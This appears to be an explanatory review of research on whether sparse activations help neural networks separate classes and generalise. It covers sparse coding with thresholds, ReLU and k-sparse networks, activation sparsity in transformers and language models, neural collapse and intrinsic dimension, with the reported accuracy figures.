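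Sparse encoding did not help with every kind of noise. When Rigamonti and colleagues drew a random line across each image, classification accuracy was 48.53% with convolution, 47.00% with sparse codes in which 51% of entries were non-zero, and 31.75% when only 9% were. The optimisation used its few non-zero entries to reconstruct the lines, which were unrelated to the class. Minimising squared error suits Gaussian noise, but a line is a strong pattern that a faithful reconstruction has to include.

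The percentages for convolution describe the code before the split into positive and negative values. After the split, about half the entries are zero, as in a typical ReLU layer. The experiment therefore compared moderately sparse codes with sparser ones, as Asghari and colleagues did with trained networks.

Which entries were non-zero mattered as much as how many. Rigamonti and colleagues also produced sparse codes with matching pursuit, a greedy method like OMP. These codes gave much lower classification accuracy than those from the L1 penalty, even with the same share of non-zeros and similar reconstruction error. They suggest that the greedy method picks up details peculiar to each image, which makes members of a class less alike.

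### Codes that were dense by the time they reached the classifier

One could object that these classifiers never received a sparse code. Rigamonti and colleagues found that every code was dense after pooling, however sparse it had been before. Pooling combines a feature's values from many positions, so the result is zero only if the feature was inactive at all of them.

The same must have happened in most of Coates and Ng's experiments. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 27 × 27 = 729 positions for a 6-by-6 patch, so the code for each quarter of the image combines roughly 180 patches. A feature that is active for 40% of patches is almost certain to be active somewhere in each quarter. The exception is OMP with one non-zero entry, which can activate at most about 200 of the 3,200 features in a quarter. It was the only encoder certain to give the classifier a sparse code, and it had the lowest accuracy.

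After pooling, Rigamonti's group also applied principal components analysis, which rotates the codes and drops the directions in which they vary least. They then used a classifier that depended only on the distances between codes. Such a system cannot benefit from the zeros themselves, by the rotation argument, so sparse encoding could help only by changing which images had codes close together.

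A later experiment addresses part of the objection. In *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier to decide whether each pixel of a retinal photograph belonged to a blood vessel. They left out pooling because it erased thin vessels, so this time the classifier received the sparse codes directly, but plain convolution still did better.

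### Sparsity in learning the filters

Sparsity may be useful for learning a dictionary even if it is not useful for encoding with it. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues (2007), from the New York University group that had linked sparse codes to classification a year earlier, made this distinction in the system they described in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*. They listed good class separation among the "well-known advantages" of sparse features, and trained their filters with a function that kept each unit close to zero for most inputs. After training, they replaced it with an ordinary smooth function, because the first function produced nearly binary codes that did not carry enough information for classification.

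This was a design choice, and their stated reason concerned codes that were nearly binary as well as sparse. But the choice agrees with the results of Rigamonti and colleagues four years later, whose best encoding penalties were much smaller than the penalty they used for learning the filters. Another paper from the New York group, *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, also suggests that losing information harms recognition. Among the methods it compares, the one with the best trade-off between reconstruction error and the information content of the code gave the best digit recognition. The codes had 200 numbers for images of 784 pixels, so expansion did not contribute to the result.

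In the 2011 study by Rigamonti's group, filters learned with a sparsity penalty gave higher accuracy than random or handcrafted ones, even when the encoder was plain convolution. The advantage over handcrafted filters was small. In the 2014 version of the experiment, learned filters reached 67.16% accuracy and a standard handcrafted set reached 66.18%. Whitening the images changed the handcrafted set's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

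None of these comparisons included filters learned without a sparsity constraint, so they cannot separate the benefit of sparsity from the benefit of learning from the images at all. Coates and Ng's results have the same limitation, because every method they used to learn a dictionary encouraged sparse codes. Randomly chosen patches did nearly as well as the learned dictionaries. The New York group also found a surprisingly small difference between learned and random filters on digits. With all 60,000 labelled examples, a network with learned filters had an error of 0.64%, and one with random filters had an error of 0.89%.

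### When a threshold helps

Coates and Ng found that a threshold improved accuracy, while Rigamonti's group found that sparse encoding made no difference to accuracy or lowered it. To find out why the results differed, the 2014 study started from Coates and Ng's published code. Accuracy was 78.18% with a threshold of 0.25 and 75.80% without one, which confirmed that the threshold helped. Converting the images to greyscale lowered accuracy to 74.08%, which explained part of the gap between the two groups' overall results.

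Rigamonti and colleagues then varied how they extracted features. The table gives a linear classifier's test accuracy without a threshold and with the best non-zero threshold they tried.

| Features | No threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping patches, 900 filters, grey | 70.08% | 74.65% |
| Overlapping patches, 900 filters, colour | 75.32% | 77.51% |
| Overlapping patches, 25 filters, grey | 54.39% | 53.32% |
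| Separate patches, 900 filters, grey | 46.90% | 46.77% |
| Separate patches, 300 filters, colour | 56.57% | 58.19% |
| Convolution, 25 filters, grey | 59.69% | 59.83% |
| Convolution, 400 filters, grey | 56.82% | 56.75% |

Rigamonti and colleagues attribute these results to redundancy. When patches overlap, a pixel in the middle of the image belongs to 36 patches of 6 by 6 pixels, and the system encodes each patch independently, so removing the weak responses improves the code. With separate patches, the system encodes each pixel only once. In the convolutional system, the filters learn to reconstruct the whole image jointly, so there is less repetition to remove. The colour images are an exception to the rule about separate patches. Rigamonti and colleagues attribute this exception to the strong correlation between the three colour channels, another form of redundancy.

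Pooling may explain how a threshold could help. Suppose one feature has a response of 0.1 at each of 100 positions, and another has a response of 5 at two positions. Both total 10, although only the second feature matches anything in the image well. A threshold of 0.25 changes the totals to 0 and 9.5. If this is what happened, the threshold helped by preventing many weak matches from adding up to a strong one, and the pooled code that the classifier received could still be dense.

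Redundancy explains some rows better than others. Overlapping patches gained nothing from a threshold when there were only 25 filters, so overlap alone is not enough for a threshold to help. The convolutional system gained nothing either, even with 400 filters and plenty of overlap. Apart from the normalisation of each patch, taking a dot product with every overlapping patch is a convolution, so the two kinds of system are similar. They also differed in pooling area, which was 16 by 16 positions for patches and 6 by 6 for convolution.

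Too high a threshold greatly reduced accuracy. In the convolutional system with 25 filters, a threshold of 0.25 reduced it from 59.69% to 36.42%. For overlapping colour patches, 0.25 was the best value, and a threshold of 1 lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points compared with no threshold. For overlapping grey patches, 1 was the best value tested.

### Few labelled images

The strongest support for sparse coding in these studies comes from tests with small training sets. On CIFAR-10, Coates and Ng found that sparse coding and the soft threshold were about equally accurate when labelled images were plentiful, but sparse coding was much more accurate when they were scarce. On STL-10, which has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, sparse coding reached 59.0% accuracy and the soft threshold 54.9%.

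Coates and Ng found a similar gap on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per class. With a dictionary learned by sparse coding, sparse codes reached 72.6% accuracy and the soft threshold 67.7%. The gap was wider with a dictionary of random samples, at 72.6% against 64.3%. They identified the constant threshold as one weakness. When they adjusted it for each input so that exactly 20 features were non-zero, accuracy with the learned dictionary rose to 70.1%.

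Fixing the number of active features therefore closed about half the gap. The rest of the gap presumably came from how sparse coding chooses its active features and sets their values. Since the soft threshold also produces zeros, this comparison supports sparse coding as a method more than sparsity in general.

The 2014 study did vary the threshold alone on a small training set, using separate grey patches and 500 training images per class, a tenth of the usual number. With 900 filters, a threshold raised accuracy from 32.51% to 35.75%, although it had not helped with the full training set. But 90 filters worked equally well without a threshold, reaching 35.94%, and the best threshold added just 0.24 points. With few labels, the extra 810 filters seem to have lowered accuracy, and the threshold recovered most of the loss.

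Sparse encoding also did not always help when labels were scarce. In the convolutional system from Rigamonti's group, plain convolution did at least as well as sparse encoding on Caltech-101 with either 15 or 30 training images per class.

### Small dictionaries and supervised learning

Coates and Ng expected the choice of dictionary to matter more when the dictionary is small, since a few vectors can cover the space of inputs only if they are chosen carefully. Fawzi, Davies and Frossard (2014) confirmed this in *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding*. Their algorithm uses class labels to learn the dictionary and the linear classifier together, with the soft threshold as encoder.

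Their system reached 77% accuracy at telling deer from horses in CIFAR-10 with only two dictionary vectors. A dictionary from clustering did not reach that accuracy even with 400. With 100 vectors, their system reached 82.8%, and sparse coding with a dictionary learned without labels reached 76.2%. However, sparse coding did better than the soft threshold combined with a dictionary from clustering.

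The soft-threshold system had an advantage over sparse coding with a dictionary learned without labels, because it learned its own dictionary from labels. On MNIST, its error was 1.32%, compared with 3.0% for that form of sparse coding. Two sparse-coding systems that also learned their dictionaries from labels had errors of 1.05% and 1.26%, so using labels made a larger difference than the choice between the two encoders.

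As Fawzi and colleagues point out, their classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The dictionary holds the hidden layer's weights, and all the units share the bias −α. The researchers fixed α at 1 and let the lengths of the dictionary vectors vary. Longer vectors produce larger dot products, which exceed the threshold more often, so the algorithm could adjust the sparsity of the code to the task during learning.

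## Sparse activations in trained networks and their test accuracy

Comparisons are less clean in networks that learn all their layers together than with a fixed dictionary, so it matters whether researchers imposed the sparsity or only observed it. They can impose it with a penalty, a cap on active units or a threshold applied after training. If they only observed that sparsity and accuracy rose together, something else, such as the size of the network, may have caused both.

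### ReLU networks in 2011

Glorot and colleagues trained 200 ReLU networks on MNIST, varying sparsity with L1 penalties of 0 to 0.01 on the activations. Test error was about the same in networks with 70% of activations at zero as in those with almost 85%, and higher beyond that. This is evidence that a good deal of sparsity does not harm test accuracy, but not that it helps, because error did not improve between 70% and 85%.

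They also compared ReLU with two activation functions that do not produce zeros in this way. Tanh maps a unit's total to between −1 and 1, and softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU that is always above zero. Some networks had pre-training, in which each layer first learned, without labels, to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies. The table gives the test error in per cent. NISTP is a set of distorted handwritten characters in 62 classes.

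| Dataset | ReLU | Tanh | Softplus | ReLU, pre-trained | Tanh, pre-trained | Softplus, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.86 | 52.62 | 53.20 | 49.96 | 50.79 | 49.52 |
| NISTP | 32.64 | 36.46 | 35.48 | 32.86 | 35.89 | 33.27 |
| NORB | 16.40 | 19.29 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 17.66 | 19.19 |

Without pre-training, ReLU networks had the lowest error on all four datasets. Between 68% and 83% of their activations were zero. Most of these zeros came from the activation function itself, and a small L1 penalty added more.

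With pre-training, softplus went from 2.3 percentage points behind ReLU to 0.4 points ahead on CIFAR-10, and drew level on MNIST. Its activations still contained no zeros, which suggests that zeros were not the reason for ReLU's earlier lead. ReLU networks were probably just easier to train from random weights. Glorot and colleagues suggested that gradients flow well through the active units. NORB does not fit this explanation, since pre-training made softplus worse there.

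A rescaled softplus, log(1 + e^(αx))/α, approaches ReLU as α grows. On NORB, its error fell from 17.68% at α = 1 to 16.54% at α = 6, close to ReLU's 16.40%, so exact zeros added very little. But at α = 6 the function maps −1 to 0.0004, so the codes were probably sparse in practice, and raising α also changed the gradients.

ReLU had no advantage in a later and much larger comparison. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) replaced GELU, another smooth activation function, with ReLU in an image classifier with about 21,000 classes, and accuracy fell from 47.78% to 47.58%.

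Glorot and colleagues also trained networks to predict the star rating of a restaurant review, from one to five. They represented each review by 5,000 zeros and ones that recorded which common words it contained.

| Representation | Share of zeros | Root mean squared error, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Raw words, no hidden layer | 99.4% | 0.885 |
| One ReLU layer | 28.9% | 0.807 |
| Three ReLU layers | 53.9% | 0.746 |
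| Three tanh layers | 0% | 0.774 |

The sparsest representation had the highest error, and three completely dense tanh layers did better than one ReLU layer, so depth clearly mattered more than sparsity. ReLU did better than tanh at equal depth, but the two also differ in how easily they train. The sparsity in this table is mostly observed, since nobody varied it separately.

Glorot and colleagues named linear separability as an advantage of sparse codes but did not measure it in their experiments. They reported the errors of whole networks and trained no probes on the hidden layers.

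Zero activations can also make training harder. No gradient passes through a ReLU unit whose output is zero, so its incoming weights are updated only on the inputs that activate it. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) treats this as a shortage of data and proposes inserting a narrow layer of linear units, which have dense outputs, between two ReLU layers. A linear layer can be merged into the weights of the next layer, so it does not let the network compute anything new. A network with this layer still reached 56.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and outperformed three pure ReLU networks. The linear layer also reduces the number of weights, which may account for some of the gain.

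### Capping or penalising activity

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) set out to test the effect of sparsity by itself. Their autoencoder computes a weighted sum for each hidden unit, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It has no other activation function and no penalty. After training it on unlabelled images, they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, which amounts to a linear probe.

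| Dataset | Hidden units | k in training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 40 | 1.54% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 25 | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 10 | 2.10% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 200 | 10.4% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 150 | 8.6% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 75 | 9.5% |

An intermediate k worked best on both datasets. With k = 100 on MNIST, the units responded to small fragments of strokes, which Makhzani and Frey considered too primitive for a linear classifier. As k fell, the units responded to longer strokes, and at k = 10 the features were too global to divide a digit into parts.

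Makhzani and Frey's classifier did best with a denser code than the one used in training. They used validation data to choose the number of active units for classification, and the best results came from 75 units on MNIST and 300 on NORB, both 7.5% of the hidden units. The New York group had also learned its filters with a sparser code than it used for classification.

The MNIST error fell from 7.20% on raw pixels to 1.35% with this network. The improvement cannot be attributed entirely to sparsity, because keeping the top k activations is also the network's only non-linearity. A fairer comparison is with the best of the other unsupervised methods tested, which had errors of 1.60% on MNIST and 9.5% on NORB.

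Training the whole network with labels then removed most of the advantage. Networks with two k-sparse layers had errors of 0.97% on MNIST and 7.4% on NORB. Networks trained with dropout, which sets a random half of the hidden units to zero at each training step but uses all of them after training, had errors of 0.85% and 7.0%.

Bakaraju and Konda (2019), in *Only sparsity based loss function for learning representations*, imposed sparsity by penalising the overlap between codes. They summed the dot products between the codes of all inputs in a batch, multiplied the sum by a coefficient λ and added it to the training loss. In autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10, raising λ to about 0.0001 increased the sparsity of the codes and the accuracy of a classifier trained on them. Raising it further increased sparsity but reduced accuracy. In a classifier with one hidden layer, the penalty worked about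 as well as dropout.

They also observed sparsity in networks without such a penalty. These networks classified points on a sphere divided into patches, each randomly assigned a class. The hidden layer became sparser as the number of patches increased. This agrees with the theory of Xie and colleagues that sparse codes suit classes with many intricate boundaries, and suggests that task difficulty can determine a network's sparsity.

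A network can also train at several levels of sparsity in turn. Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, gradually lowered the share of activations that a convolutional network could keep, removed the restriction whenever training accuracy dropped too far, and then repeated the cycle. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached a best test accuracy of 86.9%, while two versions of the cycle reached 87.97% and 88.02%.

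These figures come from one run of each method, and each is the highest test accuracy reached during training, so part of the difference could be luck. The ordinary network was also trained without data augmentation or weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, so many other forms of regularisation might have helped it as much. Wang reports that accuracy peaked after the network had returned to a relatively dense state, so the sparsest representation was not the most accurate. Imposed sparsity may still have helped as a temporary constraint during training.

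### Noisy images and wrong labels

Sparsity has made more difference to accuracy on noisy data than on clean data. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) gives a combinatorial reason to expect this. Suppose a detector fires when at least 12 of the 24 active units in its pattern are on, so it still works when half the pattern is missing. If random codes have 24 of 200 units active, fewer than one in a million will set it off by accident. If half of all units are active, about 58% will, and adding more units does not help. Raising the threshold would reduce these false matches, but the detector would then tolerate less noise.

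Ahmad and Scheinkman of Numenta tested this by imposing sparsity on convolutional networks. They kept only the top k activations in each layer and zeroed 70% of the weights into the last hidden layer. They made noisy test images by changing up to half the pixels in MNIST digits to near-white. The table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over eleven noise levels, including zero noise.

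| Network | Clean images | Average over noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU layers | 99.31% | 88.2% |
| Sparse activations and sparse weights | 99.09% | 94.3% |
| Sparse activations, dense weights | 98.2% | 91.2% |
| Sparse activations except in last hidden layer, dense weights | 98.89% | 93.0% |
| Sparse activations except in last hidden layer, sparse weights | 98.92% | 64.2% |

Sparse activations improved accuracy on noisy images even with dense weights, but lowered it by about one percentage point on clean images. Sparse weights helped only when the same layer also had sparse activations, and otherwise greatly reduced accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary network isn't quite fair, since the sparse networks had 64 filters in their second layer and the ordinary one had 30. On recordings of spoken words without noise, a sparse network was about as accurate as an ordinary one,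 and across all noise levels it gave 29% more correct answers.

Li and colleagues made a closer comparison using a vision transformer. Transformers, also used in current language models, alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different words or parts of an image, and feed-forward layers. Li and colleagues allowed at most 128 of the 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward layer to be active and did not change the training settings.

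| Test on ImageNet photographs | Ordinary network | At most 128 active units |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| 40% of training labels replaced at random | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| 80% of training labels replaced at random | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Gaussian noise in test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |

With 80% of the labels replaced, the ordinary network's test accuracy began to fall after about 45,000 training steps, while its training accuracy kept rising because it was memorising wrong labels. The capped network improved until the end of training. This is good evidence that imposed sparsity can improve generalisation when the data are corrupted. By contrast, Asghari and colleagues' top-k layers had a larger generalisation gap than ordinary ReLU layers.

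Li and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer also becomes sparse, with only about 6% of its hidden units active by the end of training, compared with 4% under the cap. The cap may have mattered most early in training, when about half the units would otherwise have been active, and for inputs that activate unusually many units.

Bricken and colleagues obtained sparsity indirectly, by adding noise to the training inputs and later removing it. In a classifier with one hidden layer, 66% of units were active without noise, and validation accuracy was 93.4%. Accuracy rose to 94.3% at both of two noise levels, with 55% of units active at the lower level and 45% at the higher. The additional sparsity brought no further gain, and training on noise can reduce overfitting even without sparsity. In small language models, layers became up to nine times as sparse with no significant effect on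 performance. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, accuracy fell from 82% to about 62%. Many of its units had died, but reducing the number of dead units did not restore the accuracy.

### Sparsity when there is nothing to generalise

Transformers with ReLU units become sparse without any penalty or cap. Li and colleagues observed this in T5, a language model from Google. About half the hidden units in its feed-forward layers were active at the start of training, and an average of 2.7% were active at the end. In the layer the team examined most closely, every unit was active for some inputs, so dead units did not explain the sparsity. About 93.5% of that layer's units were active less than a tenth of the time.

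To test whether activations become sparse only when a network finds structure that lets it generalise, Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs with random labels. When all the labels were random, the photographs contained no information about them, so learning them could not help the network with new images. Even so, fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active. When 50% or 70% of the labels were random, the activations were sparser than with the correct labels.

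With images of random pixels, too, fewer than 10% of the units in every layer were active. In a further experiment, the network received random images with random labels and never saw the same image twice, so it could not memorise them. Between 10% and 20% of the units in the middle layers were then active, still far fewer than at the start of training.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how training begins. Suppose that a ReLU layer has activations aⱼ, and that unit j adds aⱼvⱼ to the output, where vⱼ is its vector of outgoing weights. For a target y, the squared error is

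½‖Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y‖²

and its rate of change with the activation of an active unit i is

vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y)

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random with mean zero, and are independent of y and of one another. Every term except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² therefore averages to zero, and that term is positive. An active unit adds a random vector to the output, which increases the expected error whatever the target is, so gradient descent reduces the unit's activation. This argument applies only at the start, because the outgoing weights soon depend on the labels. In T5, however, the share of active units continued to fall for some time and then stayed low.

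Sparsity in a trained network is poor evidence that the network generalises. Li and colleagues found that the share of active units in T5 was nearly the same on training data as on new data, so it would not reveal a generalisation gap. They also found that this share was lower in deeper and wider transformers. Since larger models are often more accurate, a correlation between sparsity and accuracy across models could be due to size alone.

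Experiments on double descent separate some of these factors. In double descent, test error falls as a network gets wider, rises around the width at which the network can just fit its training data, then falls again. The pattern is most pronounced when some training labels are wrong. Gu (2024), in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, measured the activity of networks with one hidden layer of up to 1,000 units, trained on 4,000 MNIST digits. Gu observed sparsity without imposing it through a penalty or cap.

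With correct labels, the share of active units rose as the layer widened to about eight units, then fell steadily. Wrong labels made the activations even sparser, although they increased the test error. The network first became wide enough to fit its training data at about 20 units with 20% wrong labels, and at about 40 with more wrong labels. Test error rose as the width approached these values and fell beyond them, while the share of active units mostly fell throughout. In the convolutional networks Gu trained on CIFAR-10, activations did not become sparser with width. Gu concluded that sparse activations are not the main reason why very wide networks generalise well.

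### Zeroing activations in trained language models

Researchers can also impose sparsity after training, mainly to save computation, by setting a language model's smaller activations to zero. Szatkowski and colleagues measured how much sparsity Gemma, Llama and Qwen models tolerate, averaging the results over nine tasks, including science questions, trivia and common-sense reasoning.

The number of zeros that activations tolerated depended on the part of the network as well as the size of the model. The activations just before the last matrix multiplication of a feed-forward layer tolerated the most. They are computed partly from a "gate", which multiplies other activations by the output of a smooth activation function. In most of the models, the gate did not tolerate more zeros than the inputs of the feed-forward layer, although its activation function already shrinks many values. Models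 generally tolerated sparser activations on tasks where they were more accurate to begin with.

Losses are easier to see with perplexity, a more sensitive measure that reflects how much probability a model gives to each word that actually comes next in a text. Lower values are better. A model that always chose at random among eight equally likely words would have a perplexity of 8. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared dense models with versions in which TEAL, an existing method, had zeroed the smaller inputs to their layers.

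| Model | Dense | 50% zeros | 50% zeros, repaired | 60% zeros | 60% zeros, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 | 11.62 | 9.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 | 11.38 | 10.42 |

Every sparse version did worse than its dense original. At 50% activation sparsity, perplexity rose by 40% in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and by 24% in the 8-billion-parameter version. This agrees with the finding that larger models tend to tolerate more sparsity.

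To repair the sparse model, Xu and colleagues added a learned vector to the sparse inputs of a layer and trained it to bring the model's predictions closer to those of the dense model. The vector is the same for every input, so its effect can be folded into the layer's bias without adding computation. A constant vector can correct only the average effect of the missing activations. In Llama3-8B at 50% zeros, it reversed about a third of the increase in perplexity, and the rest presumably depends on the input.

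These experiments measure how well a model performs after activations it learned to use are set to zero. A model trained from the start with the same share of zeros might do better, as Li and colleagues' capped transformers did. With a suitable cap k, both the language and vision versions came close to the accuracy of ordinarily trained models.

### Sparser states for harder inputs

A single model's activations can also be sparser for some inputs than for others. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the last hidden state of language models, the list of numbers from which a model predicts the next word. They used measures of concentration, such as Hoyer's measure and the share of the total squared activation in the largest 10% of entries, because these numbers are rarely zero. They observed sparsity in these models but did not change it.

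The last hidden state was sparser, on average, for harder mathematics problems, questions with more wrong answer choices, prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, and longer texts. This is the opposite of what one would expect if sparser states indicated better performance.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is weak for individual inputs. They report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹ in a test with 10,000 mathematics problems, but with that many problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value, and it would account for only 5% of the variation. The types of difficulty also overlap, because adding wrong answers makes a prompt longer, and longer texts had more concentrated states anyway. The effect was mainly confined to the last layer and was weaker and less consistent in the middle of the network.

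To find out why unfamiliar inputs have sparser representations than familiar ones, Jin and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial facts linked by logical rules, with no penalty on activations in the training objective. Its hidden states first became more concentrated, then spread out again as the model mastered the training data. The researchers argue that familiar inputs develop dense representations, while those of unfamiliar inputs stay comparatively sparse because training has not finished spreading them out. The pattern appeared only in models that were large enough and had trained for long enough.

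## Networks that separate classes without sparse codes

The hidden states of Jin and colleagues' small transformer became less sparse again as it learned its training data, which raises the question of how well a network can separate classes with a dense code. Research on neural collapse, an arrangement of codes that appears late in training, shows that a network can separate its training examples perfectly without a sparse code. Experiments on class selectivity show that a network can also classify well when few of its units respond much more strongly to one class than to others.

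### Neural collapse

A network often stops making errors on its training data well before training ends. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, is still above zero at that point, because the network can become more confident in its correct answers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets and tracked the last hidden layer, from which a linear classifier picks the class. Four things happened as training went on:

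1. The codes of each class gathered at their mean, until almost no variation within the class remained.
2. The class means became equally far from the overall mean, with the same angle between every pair.
3. The classifier's weights for each class came to point from the overall mean towards that class's mean.
4. The classifier came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

The size of the angle follows from simple algebra. Suppose that there are C equally common classes, that each class mean is at distance 1 from the overall mean, and that the cosine of the angle between any two is c. The vectors from the overall mean to the class means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

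C + C(C − 1)c = 0

This gives c = −1/(C − 1), the cosine of the widest angle that C vectors can all have with one another. Two classes are on opposite sides of the overall mean, and any two of ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.

With three classes, the cosine is −½, so the class means lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The table gives two codes with this arrangement. Collapse is complete in both, so all examples of a class have the same code.

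| Class | Sparse code | Dense code | Either code minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 2 | 2, −1, −1 |
| B | 0, 3, 0 | 2, 5, 2 | −1, 2, −1 |
| C | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 5 | −1, −1, 2 |

The dense code is the sparse code with 2 added to every activation. This moves the triangle without changing its shape or size, so with either code a flat boundary separates any one class from the other two with a margin of 1.84, although Hoyer's measure is 1 for the sparse code and 0.23 for the dense one. The dense code's vectors are longer only because of the added constant, which the classifier's bias can cancel.

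Collapse depends on distances and angles, which rotation preserves, so it does not require any zeros. Training need not favour zeros either. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) analyses a simplified model in which the codes of the last hidden layer can take any values. With the usual classification loss and weight decay, which penalises large weights, all global minima have the equal-angle arrangement and differ only by rotations and similar transformations.

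Some ReLU networks do separate classes with sparse codes. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. In these networks, the mean codes of different classes end up at right angles to one another. ReLU activations are never negative, so two codes can be at right angles only if no unit is active in both. Each class therefore has its own set of units, and with ten equally common classes, at most 10% of units are active for the average training example.

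The theorem requires inputs that correlate positively within a class and negatively between classes. Such classes are already linearly separable, since the dot product with any one example is positive for inputs from its own class and negative for inputs from the others. In this case, sparsity results from training on separable classes, so it cannot explain why they are separable.

Neural collapse means that a dense code can separate the training classes as widely as a sparse one. The sparse code in the table does equally well, so neural collapse is not evidence that sparse codes separate the classes worse.

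### From training images to new images

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse also improves generalisation. Test accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset between the point when training error first reached roughly zero and the end of training. The median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in the other three, including a drop from 65.04% to 62.38% for one network on ImageNet.

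This is weak evidence that collapse itself helps. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, also fell during training, and that can raise accuracy. The researchers also chose the starting learning rate that gave each network the best test result in the last pass through the training data, which favours the later figure.

Collapse on the training data does not guarantee that new images will have codes near the right class mean. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the variation within classes, relative to the distances between class means, for training and test images. This ratio fell close to zero for the training images in many of their experiments, but never for the test images. They also point out that a network's training codes could collapse perfectly while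 it classifies new images at random. Conversely, a network that sees each training image at most once can generalise well without any collapse.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites an earlier experiment showing that the last hidden layer can collapse even when the labels are random. Collapse can therefore occur when there is nothing to generalise, as can the sparse activations that Li and colleagues found under random labels.

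*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) describes a more limited benefit, which is that collapse makes the classifier more tolerant of small deviations from the class means. If the hidden layers give a new image a code close to its class mean, the equal spacing of the means makes it likely that this mean is still the nearest one. The hidden layers therefore have to generalise to new images before collapse can help.

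### What remains inside a collapsed class

If collapse were also complete for new images, the last hidden layer would encode only an image's predicted class. Yang and colleagues tested this by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and training a network on only the five merged labels. The codes formed five clusters, but small differences within each cluster still separated the images into their two original classes, even after 1,000 epochs of training.

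The researchers then used an algorithm to split each cluster in two without labels, and trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. When they matched the groups to the original classes to give the best score, the probe was more than 93% accurate on test images. If the collapse had been complete, its accuracy could not have exceeded 50%, because the two classes in each pair would have had the same code.

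These differences were tiny compared with the distances between clusters. The probe could still use them, but the margin for such fine distinctions is small.

Hui and colleagues found that more collapsed networks were less accurate when reused for a new task. They trained networks on two broad classes, such as odd and even digits, saved them at several stages, and then trained each saved network further on the individual classes. The more collapsed networks had also trained for longer on the broad classes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of collapse. The information that distinguishes the individual classes may survive, as in Yang and colleagues' networks, but be harder to use in further training.

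Apicella and colleagues also train hidden layers to separate classes without waiting for collapse, by attaching a linear classifier to each hidden layer during training. Their method has no term for sparsity. They report higher test accuracy in all 13 of their comparisons. A ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, improved from 86.3% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10. With shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, the gain was only 0.2 points, from 94.4% to 94.6%. Separation and generalisation thus improved together here without any pressure towards sparse codes, though the method also had extra coefficients to tune.

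### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of codes is the smallest number of parameters needed to describe them. A circle spans two dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single angle specifies each point. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found that the codes in trained networks have an intrinsic dimension far smaller than the number of units. This dimension rises over the first layers and falls towards the last. Networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer tended to have higher test accuracy.

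This is compatible with Cover's theorem, by which more dimensions make classes easier to separate. The theorem concerns the number of dimensions that the codes span, and a curved set of codes can span many dimensions while having a low intrinsic dimension. For example, ten codes of the form (t, t², t³, …, t¹⁰), each with a different positive value of t, lie on a curve of intrinsic dimension 1, because a single number determines each code. They are also linearly independent, so a linear classifier can separate them under any labelling, even though none of their entries is zero.

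Ansuini and colleagues did not find these patterns in untrained networks, in networks trained on random labels, or with linear measures of dimension such as principal components analysis. Intrinsic dimension may therefore be a better sign of generalisation than sparsity, which also appears under random labels. But its link with accuracy is a correlation, and estimating it reliably requires enough data points. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example that stretching a set of codes greatly along one direction can reduce the estimate to 1, although the true dimension is unchanged. The paper suggests that such problems can produce an apparent rise in intrinsic dimension in the first layers.

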